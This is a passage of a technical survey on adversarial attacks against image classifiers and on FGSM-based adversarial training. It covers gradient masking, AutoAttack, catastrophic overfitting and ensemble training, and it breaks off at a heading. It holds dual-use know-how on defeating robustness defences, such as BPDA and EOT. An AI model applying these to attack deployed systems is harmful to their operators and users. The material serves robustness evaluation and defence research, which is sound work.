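With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ makes it continue until the target class leads by κ, which produces examples more likely to transfer. The attack is slow. When Carlini and Wagner compared possible objectives, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. The attack yields a distance for each image. Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and whose distance exceeds ε.

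Their main target was defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. This defence divides the logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards. With T = 100, the final logits are roughly 100 times larger than usual, so a lead of 3 for the top class becomes a lead of about 300. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of the other classes then round to zero, and so does the gradient. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it returns the image unchanged and the classifier only appears to resist the attack.

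The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average L2 change of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the undefended network, so distillation had only a small effect. Dividing the logits by T again should restore the gradient, and it did make another older attack work. FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Repairing an obvious fault in the gradient therefore does not guarantee that FGSM will find the errors.

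### AutoAttack

Each of these attacks can fail because of a bad setting. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps, with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.
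- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. Croce and Hein had introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), where each restart begins at a random point half as far from the clean image as the best example so far.
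- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses the model's scores and no gradients.

The DLR loss deals with the problem that defensive distillation exposed. In its simplest form, it is the highest logit among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. For logits of 12, 9 and 6, with the first class correct, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged but reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.05 to zero.

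AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four of its attacks, so its score is a union accuracy. The table shows robust accuracy for three CIFAR-10 classifiers at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. One is by Mądry and colleagues, and the other two are from 2020 papers by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published score |
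|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the Mądry classifier, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On the Pang classifier, changing the loss and targeting particular classes lowers accuracy from 89.5% to zero. On the Xiao classifier, FAB finds no adversarial examples, while random search lowers accuracy more than any gradient-based attack.

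Croce and Hein tested 49 defended models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had run 200 steps of PGD from 180 starts. Careful use of PGD can therefore be enough, but few of the original evaluations were that careful. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

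### Attacks that ignore the target's gradient

Transfer and query attacks are useful against masked gradients, but they are usually weaker than PGD against a classifier with good gradients. On the CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues tested, PGD reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while PGD examples made against a separately trained copy reduced it to only 64.2%. Examples made against an ordinarily trained version left accuracy at 86.0%, barely below the clean accuracy. Passing only a transfer test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. If a defence is less accurate under transfer attacks than under PGD, there is a problem with its gradients.

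Transfer depends on both the source model and the confidence of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence examples against an ordinary network by raising the confidence parameter κ, and these also fooled the distilled network. They recommend that designers of any defence show that it stops such transfer.

Query attacks need no source model, and the decision-based kind still works when a defence hides or distorts its scores.

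### Signs of gradient masking

Comparing these attacks can reveal gradient masking even when no single score looks suspicious. Most of the signs below come from Carlini and colleagues and from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Each sign would be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attacks were working properly.

- FGSM does more damage than BIM or PGD. Many small steps should find at least as much as one large step, so the longer search is probably stuck or has a bad step size. This applies only to white-box attacks, because FGSM examples can transfer better than PGD examples even when nothing is wrong.
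- BIM and PGD give very different scores. With the same steps, they differ only in where they start. On the classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, PGD runs from different points ended with similar losses, so a wide gap suggests that the gradient at the clean image is flat or misleading.
- A transfer or query attack does more damage than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could have made the same change, so the gradient must have led the search away from it.
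- Accuracy stays high at a huge ε. At ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right with ten equally common classes. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and accuracy should be zero.
- A larger ε does not increase the success rate. Every change that a small budget permits is also available under a larger one. FGSM can show this pattern without masking, because a longer step may overshoot, so it is a clearer sign with PGD.
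- More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy. The search has not finished, and the published score depends on when the tester stopped.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A search with a useful gradient should not lose to blind guessing.

The fourth sign appears in a published FGSM result. Mądry and colleagues point to a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, although a budget that large lets an attacker turn any image plain grey. They conclude that evaluations with FGSM alone are not fully reliable.

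A defence can seem robust because the attack used to test it missed adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found this with an ensemble whose designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Making the PGD steps three times larger cut accuracy to 26%, and running the attack three times per image, with 250 steps, cut it to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean one. Repeating that attack a few times brought accuracy to zero.

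A stable score is more reassuring, but it is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a classifier whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when PGD took 100 steps. An outside tester then added 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9% on 1,000 images. AutoAttack later gave 54.9% on the full test set. The original score was a few points too high, but the defence kept most of its measured accuracy.

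### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, a form of masking that follows from the defence's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the designers had set. The six were left with between 0% and 9% accuracy, not counting any adversarial training the papers had added. The seventh kept 55%.

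The study distinguishes three causes and gives a remedy for each. Shattered gradients come from operations with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.34 and 0.36 both become three ones followed by seven zeros, so a small change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attacker runs the defence unchanged when classifying the image, but substitutes a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the defence only cleans up the image and returns a similar one, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step were absent.

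Stochastic gradients arise when a defence alters the image or the network at random. A gradient from one random draw may not work for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a network repeatedly, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous. The attacker then rewrites the problem so that the search does not have to go through all those passes.

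Two defences did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the scores claimed for them. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. The other had only about 15% accuracy at half that ε. Usable gradients make a score more believable without making the classifier robust. The nine papers are a small sample from one year, so the seven with obfuscated gradients are not an estimate of how common the problem is among defences in general.

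### A defence undone by one line of code

Six years later, the same errors got through peer review at a leading security conference. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes the defence, called Sabre. Its designers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, where turning every image grey limits any classifier to about 10%. In another case, they reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. They attributed the increase to the defence removing noise from the images. Carlini replied that an attack that changed nothing would then have reduced accuracy more than theirs did.

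The evaluation code applied BPDA to one of the defence's steps, so the attacks followed an approximate gradient even though the real one was available. Carlini changed one line to use the real gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then released a version with an extra rounding step. Attacking this version did require BPDA, but the evaluation code didn't apply it to that step. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence. Carlini broke a third version by disabling one line. BPDA weakened the attack on the first version but was needed for the second, so a tester has to understand the defence to know which gradient to use.

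Using several attacks had done little to make Sabre's evaluation reliable. In a reply printed in Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Sabre's designers say they had used FGSM, PGD, PGD with EOT, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. The first four all follow the model's gradient, so one fault in the gradient code can weaken all four. The designers considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model and had left attacks built specifically against Sabre for future work.

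### FGSM as the main test today

The best argument for FGSM is that it takes little compute. It computes one gradient per image, while a 20-step PGD attack computes 20. AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries for an image that withstands all its component attacks. Developers can therefore rerun FGSM as a quick check after every change to a model or its code. A sudden drop in the score would be a reason to investigate. A rise is harder to interpret, since it could come from a more robust model or from a gradient that no longer guides the attack. FGSM is also worth including in a larger evaluation, because checking for the first sign of masking requires comparing FGSM and PGD scores.

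Some recent work gives FGSM a larger role. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), on attacking and protecting image datasets, uses FGSM to make its adversarial images. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, has AI agents audit models that predict illness or death from tables of patient data. Resistance to FGSM makes up 35% of the audit's 100-point security score. The other parts measure privacy, the accuracy of the model's stated probabilities, and the distance to the decision boundary.

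One of the models, a set of decision trees trained on FGSM examples, got a perfect FGSM mark and 90.41 overall. Decision trees have no gradient, so the audit uses one from a simpler substitute model. Eniolade suggests that the trees may resist the attack, or that the substitute's gradient may never have pointed in a harmful direction. The audit's results don't show which explanation is right. A model needs 80 points for the verdict "production", so this one would lose that verdict if a better attack reduced its FGSM mark from 1 to below about 0.70, even with every other mark unchanged.

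Ensemble defences raise the same problem. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for a simulated driving agent that has learned by trial and error. The defence processes the agent's observations in three ways and averages the results. One component adds random noise, another is a network that reconstructs normal observations, and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation. In a highway simulation, FGSM raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. The ensemble reduced it to 0.09, while each component alone reduced it only to between 0.24 and 0.26.

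This is a large improvement against the attack Mohan and colleagues used, but they calculated the gradient on the undefended agent and then passed the altered observation through the defence. The attack is therefore, in effect, a transfer attack from the undefended system to the defended one, and it takes only a single step. An attacker who knew about the defence could calculate the gradient through the reconstruction network and the pattern filter, and average over the random noise. Mohan and colleagues list PGD, Carlini-Wagner and transfer attacks as future experiments, so their results do not yet show whether the ensemble resists attacks other than FGSM.

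## Training a classifier on its own FGSM examples

FGSM's speed matters more in training than in testing. A tester attacks each image once, but adversarial training needs a new attack on every image in every epoch (a full pass through the training data), because the model keeps changing. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 100 epochs takes five million attacks, so using one gradient step per attack instead of ten saves most of the computation. However, a classifier trained on a weak attack may resist only that attack.

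### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues treat adversarial training as a min-max problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on an image x with label y. Training looks for

min over θ of the average, over the training images, of [ max of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ].

The inner maximum is the loss after the most harmful change to each image. The outer minimum selects the weights that cope best with those changes. Training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum. With FGSM, the procedure is:

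1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Turn each image into an FGSM example, using the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels. Some versions average this with the loss on the clean images.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

FGSM training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training because it needs one forward and backward pass through the network to make the examples and another to adjust the weights. Training on ten-step PGD examples needs eleven such passes.

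The weight update in step 4 treats the altered images as fixed. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative gives no information about how the next attack will change with the new weights.

For logistic regression this does no harm, because FGSM finds the true worst case and so FGSM training solves the real min-max problem. In the earlier notation, it minimises the average of log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − ys)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The only ways to lower this loss are to widen the margin ys or to shrink the weights that the attack exploits. Later experiments showed that neural networks can lower their FGSM training loss in another way.

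### The 2015 result

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports the first experiment of this kind. The training loss gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM examples. For a maxout network on MNIST at ε = 0.25, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs.

The direction of the change was essential. A network trained instead on images with every pixel moved up or down by ε at random still had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a hard example to learn from.

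The adversarially trained network had a 19.6% error rate on FGSM examples made against the original network, compared with 17.9% on examples made against itself. This gap of 1.7 percentage points was a small early sign of gradient masking, and the gap was much larger on ImageNet.

### Lowering the loss by weakening the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the FGSM training problem has two very different kinds of solution. One is a robust model, for which no image within the budget has a high loss. The other, which they call a degenerate minimum, is a model whose loss is low at the one point that FGSM reaches but high elsewhere in the budget. This second solution is possible because the weights determine both the model's answers and the gradient that the attack follows.

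The one-pixel classifier from the previous section misclassifies the image when the pixel rises by between 1 and 3. FGSM training with ε = 4 would use only the clean image and the image with the pixel raised by 4. The classifier gets both right by a wide margin, so the training loss is low. The errors in between don't add to the loss, so reducing the loss doesn't require correcting them.

Tramèr and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples had weakened the attack itself. They studied the Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with the least-likely-class variant of FGSM, at budgets up to 16/256. Examples made against this classifier caused 31.1% error on another network, Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made against an ordinary Inception v3. If the classifier had merely memorised the patterns that FGSM produces, its gradients could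 still have yielded examples that fool other models.

They also compared the single step with an iterative attack on 1,000 images. On the ordinary model, the single step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss. After adversarial training, this approximation ratio was 7%. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to an image, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was longer on average than in the ordinary model, at 0.17 against 0.10, so it had not vanished, but it was a poor indicator of where the loss was high.

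Single-step examples made against other networks caused the model 35% to 36% error, compared with 26.6% for examples made from its own gradient and 22.0% for clean images. This undermined Kurakin and colleagues' expectation that the model would resist attackers without access to its weights. They expected this because they had found that the model resisted single-step attacks and that multi-step examples rarely transferred between models.

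### R+FGSM: a random step first

When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found sharp curvature very close to the clean image. Their R+FGSM attack therefore moves away from the clean image before it computes a gradient:

x* = x + α · sign(z),

x′ = x* + (ε − α) · sign(gradient of the loss at x*).

Here z is noise from a normal distribution, with a separate draw for each pixel value, and α is smaller than ε. The first line moves every pixel value up or down by α at random. The second adds an FGSM step of size ε − α, so no pixel value moves by more than ε in total. The attack still needs only one gradient.

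On a linear model, R+FGSM would be weaker than FGSM. With α = ε/2, the random first step moves about half the pixel values the wrong way, and the second step only brings them back to where they started. In the four-pixel example with a budget of 2, the average rise in loss would be 7.1 instead of 14.2. On real ImageNet classifiers, however, the random step made the attack stronger. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images at ε = 16/256, using the least-likely-class variant throughout.

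| Classifier | Single step | Random step, then single step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 appeared to withstand the plain FGSM attack on 73.4% of images, but the figure fell to 35.2% when the attack began with a random half-step. On this model, a random first step helped the attack more than a first step along the gradient at the clean image.

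Training on R+FGSM examples did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD. Their remedy was to generate some of the training examples using other, fixed models, whose gradients training could not alter.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works well for many epochs before it fails. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls almost to zero, usually within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

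Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail. Pan trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In one run, accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Across three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between two of these checkpoints:

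- accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%;
- accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
- the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

By the second checkpoint, the training attack no longer produced harmful changes. The model was in effect training on clean images, which is consistent with the rise in clean accuracy. Images on which the correct class had the smallest lead tended to fail first, and the order was similar in a second training run.

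The contrast is greater with a larger perturbation budget. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with random-start FGSM at a budget of 16/255. At its best checkpoint, the model had 34.3% accuracy under FGSM and 26.0% under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, it had 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. FGSM accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had become more robust after that checkpoint.

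FGSM can still expose the collapse if the tester varies ε. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model trained at 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply for an FGSM step of 2/255 but stayed high for 6/255, although the smaller change should be easier to withstand. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the model handles changes of about the size it trained on but fails on smaller ones.

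### Catching the collapse during training

The training loss does not reveal the collapse, so someone has to run a stronger attack alongside the training. A workable routine is:

1. Set aside some training images for validation. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, use 1,000 for CIFAR-10.
2. After every epoch, attack them with at least ten steps of PGD at the training budget.
3. Save the weights whenever this accuracy reaches a new high.
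4. If it falls well below the high, stop or go back to the saved weights.
5. Run AutoAttack on separate test images before reporting a score.

The check takes little compute. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images require 10,000 gradient computations, while an epoch of FGSM training on the other 49,000 images requires about 98,000.

The alarm threshold should depend on how much accuracy normally fluctuates. In 600 epochs of healthy training with one method, Pan never saw validation accuracy more than 6.5 percentage points below its best. In the first bad epoch of every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below. Pan therefore set the alarm at 8 points and reset the weights to a running average when it triggered. On one run, the final AutoAttack accuracy was 50.6%. With the threshold at 10 points, the alarm triggered one epoch later on the same run and the final accuracy was 7.9%, because the average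 already included some weights from the collapse. Another training method may need a different threshold.

Testing with too few PGD steps can also hide a collapse. During one collapse, accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack while the model failed under the ten-step attack. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not a reliable warning of collapse, since gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.

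Even ten-step PGD can miss a collapse. One of Pan's models kept 59% accuracy on the validation images under this attack, but had 25.6% accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD. Pan attributes this to the model memorising the validation images. The final AutoAttack test is meant to catch such cases.

Teymourian and colleagues propose an earlier warning that adds little computation, since training already computes nearly everything it requires. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity between two gradients of the loss with respect to the image, one at the attack's starting point and one at the finished adversarial example. The two gradients agree if the loss is close to linear. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. A check made once per epoch would be too infrequent to use this warning, but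 a program that monitors every batch could respond in time.

### Random starts, more noise and aligned gradients

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter reported in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that single-step training could produce models about as robust as those from PGD training, given a well-chosen step size and early stopping. Their method, FGSM-RS, starts each attack from a random point within the budget, takes one gradient step and clips the result back to the budget.

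FGSM-RS is close to R+FGSM, which had failed on MNIST, but the step sizes differ. R+FGSM with α = ε/2 moves pixels by an average of ε/2 in the gradient's direction. With a full step of ε, FGSM-RS moves them by an average of three quarters of ε, because half the pixels start displaced in that direction and end at the limit of ε, while the rest end between 0 and ε. The training examples are therefore stronger, and they still vary from one epoch to the next.

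*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge et al., 2022) extends this approach with N-FGSM, which draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result. Some training examples lie outside the budget, which is harmless as long as the tester keeps to it. Without clipping, the noise no longer reduces the average size of the gradient step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign (2020) reduces the curvature directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. When the penalty is lower, the loss is closer to linear, so a single step better approximates the worst case. The extra computation makes GradAlign almost as slow as PGD training.

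None of these repairs works everywhere. Zhao and colleagues found that FGSM-RS and GradAlign collapsed in all three runs on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255. N-FGSM does well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget on the medical image dataset PathMNIST.

### Competing explanations

Loss curvature describes how a collapsed model behaves around an image, but it doesn't explain why training moves towards such a model or why it doesn't recover. To look for an explanation, Pan compares the model's current weights with their running average. The average moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each batch, so it reflects roughly the last five epochs. The model with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the model with the current weights collapsed.

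Pan then moved in small steps along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, so training gets almost no signal that would push the weights back. This is good evidence about why the collapse persists, but weaker evidence about what starts it. Pan attributes the drift mainly to random noise in the weight updates, but also finds that the drift has a persistent direction in plain FGSM training, which such noise would not produce.

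Resetting plain FGSM training to its average gave only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, because the average was drifting too. Resetting worked better with a method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Two of four runs without resets collapsed and mean accuracy was 29.1%, compared with no collapses and 50.5% in four runs with resets. However, a reset was triggered in only one of those last four runs, so resetting can't account for the whole improvement. Pan also calculates that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

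Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker plants by adding a pattern to training images that the model learns to respond to. They propose that FGSM changes come to contain a faint pattern for each class, which the model uses to recognise the label. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found. To test their explanation, Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages FGSM changes from resembling the average change for their class. At 16/255, this raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 34.0%.

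That result supports the idea but does not prove it, because the extra term may just make the training examples more varied, as random noise does. Other measurements fit the idea less well. After the collapse, the changes for different classes overlapped almost completely, and Zhao and colleagues accept that any class pattern is a small part of those changes.

The backdoor comparison also suggested two remedies. One epoch of training on clean images restored collapsed models, but they tended to collapse again. Penalising weights far from their layer's average had a longer-lasting effect. Training was stable in all three runs, and final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 36.2%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 15.7%, so even a stable model was not very robust at this budget.

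The two accounts differ on where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a few unusual weights are responsible for the network's response to FGSM. When Pan restored the earlier values of the parts of the network that had changed most, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Pan concludes that the damage is spread across the network. The experiments used different budgets and training methods, so both explanations could be correct.

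*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a measure of how much classes share features drops sharply when the collapse occurs, and infers that the model has lost these shared features. The drop coincides with the loss of robustness, so it could equally be a cause or a consequence of that loss.

### Adapting the step size

SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the attack's step when the loss is curved, so that the step does not jump past points that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 4 at the starting point and a slope of 2 after one unit. If the slope keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero two units from the start, and a longer step would overshoot the peak. In general, if a step of α reduces the slope to a fraction v of its initial value, the peak is α/(1 − v) from the start.

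SORA estimates v as a running average over batches, using gradients that training has already computed. It sets the maximum step for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − v), capped at twice the budget. At ε = 8/255 on the 0–1 pixel scale, the cap applies when v exceeds about 0.68. When v is 0.5, the maximum is 0.04, or about 10/255. Each pixel value gets its own random step between zero and the maximum, which also stops the model from overfitting to one size of change.

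On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout, so adapting it made little difference. On PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step and did far better than other fast methods:

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
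| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AAER penalises adversarial examples that have a lower loss than the clean image. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step from SORA, accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. In their comparison, the older methods use one fixed configuration for all datasets, which may put those methods at a disadvantage. They searched for better settings, but found none for the competing methods they tuned that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

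### Changing the loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change what training minimises. Let f be the logits on the clean image, f′ the logits on the adversarial example, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at f. Their loss is

L(f) + g · (f′ − f) + ¼‖f′ − f‖².

The curvature of cross-entropy as a function of the logits is at most ½, so this expression is an upper bound on the loss on the adversarial example. For example, if the first class is correct and the logits change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 1, the loss on the adversarial example is 1.31 and the bound is 1.73. Minimising the bound lowers the loss on clean images and discourages large changes in the logits.

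However, the bound covers only the adversarial example the attack found, so a poor attack still guides training poorly. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fit this. With the new loss, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 45.8% to 47.3% for gradient alignment. For FGSM-RS, it fell from 43.3% to 38.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee suggest that FGSM-RS often produces misleading examples and that the new loss smooths the model around the wrong points. N-FGSM training took 0.70 hours with the new loss and 0.58 hours without it, while PGD training took 2.34 hours.

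### Accuracy and cost against PGD training

Papers on fast training often use different networks, schedules and amounts of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same network for each dataset, 100 epochs of training and no extra data. They ran each method three times and selected the weights with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs for AutoAttack.

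| Training method | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 |
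| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

LIET removes label information from the training attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and adversarial images across a whole batch. Both come within half a percentage point of the best PGD result and take about 40% as long. N-FGSM is less than three points below that result and takes little more than a quarter of the time. GradAlign is hard to justify on these figures, since it is about as accurate as N-FGSM but takes almost three times as long.

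The benchmark averages the weights over time and selects a checkpoint by its PGD score, so plain FGSM's 37.3% does not show that it avoids catastrophic overfitting. The fast methods beat ordinary PGD training partly because they use weight averaging, so PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison.

Testing with PGD alone would give the wrong ranking. LIET beats averaged PGD training under 50-step PGD but not under AutoAttack. Another method, SSAT, drops from 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD to 38.3% under AutoAttack.

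The ranking also changes with the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, LIET reached 19.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.8% for averaged PGD training, and took 40% as long. NuAT, the best fast method on CIFAR-10, reached only 10.2%, below the 14.9% of plain FGSM.

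## Training one classifier on examples made against several others

Ensemble adversarial training takes most of the gradients for its training examples from other classifiers, whose weights stay fixed. This is meant to stop the classifier being trained from weakening the attack it trains on. Researchers still test new attacks on the first ImageNet models trained this way, so there is a long record of how well the defence works against attacks that were not available to its designers.

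### The procedure

Tramèr and colleagues begin with two or three ordinary classifiers already trained on the same images. Training the new classifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Pick a source at random, either one of the fixed classifiers or the classifier in training.
3. Use the source's gradient to turn half of the images into single-step adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the researchers used the least-likely-class variant of FGSM.
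4. Adjust the weights of the classifier in training to lower its loss on the mixed batch.
5. Go on to the next batch and pick a source again.

In ordinary FGSM training, the loss on an altered image is

L(θ, x + ε · sign(g(θ, x)), y),

where g(θ, x) is the gradient with respect to the image for a model with weights θ. The weights θ appear in both the answer and the attack. When the source is a fixed classifier with weights φ, the loss becomes

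L(θ, x + ε · sign(g(φ, x)), y).

Training can't change φ, so the only way to lower this loss is to classify the altered image better. The examples are still worth training on because many of them transfer. However, the classifier might learn to handle only the patterns that these few sources produce. The procedure also solves only part of the original problem, because with two fixed sources about a third of the batches still use the classifier's own gradient.

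A fixed classifier always has the same gradient on the same image, so a developer can calculate these gradients once and store them. With three fixed sources, only about one batch in four would then need a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the models in memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Their Inception v3 classifiers needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for ordinary single-step training. They attribute the slower training to the smaller batches and the harder examples.

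### What the theorem assumes

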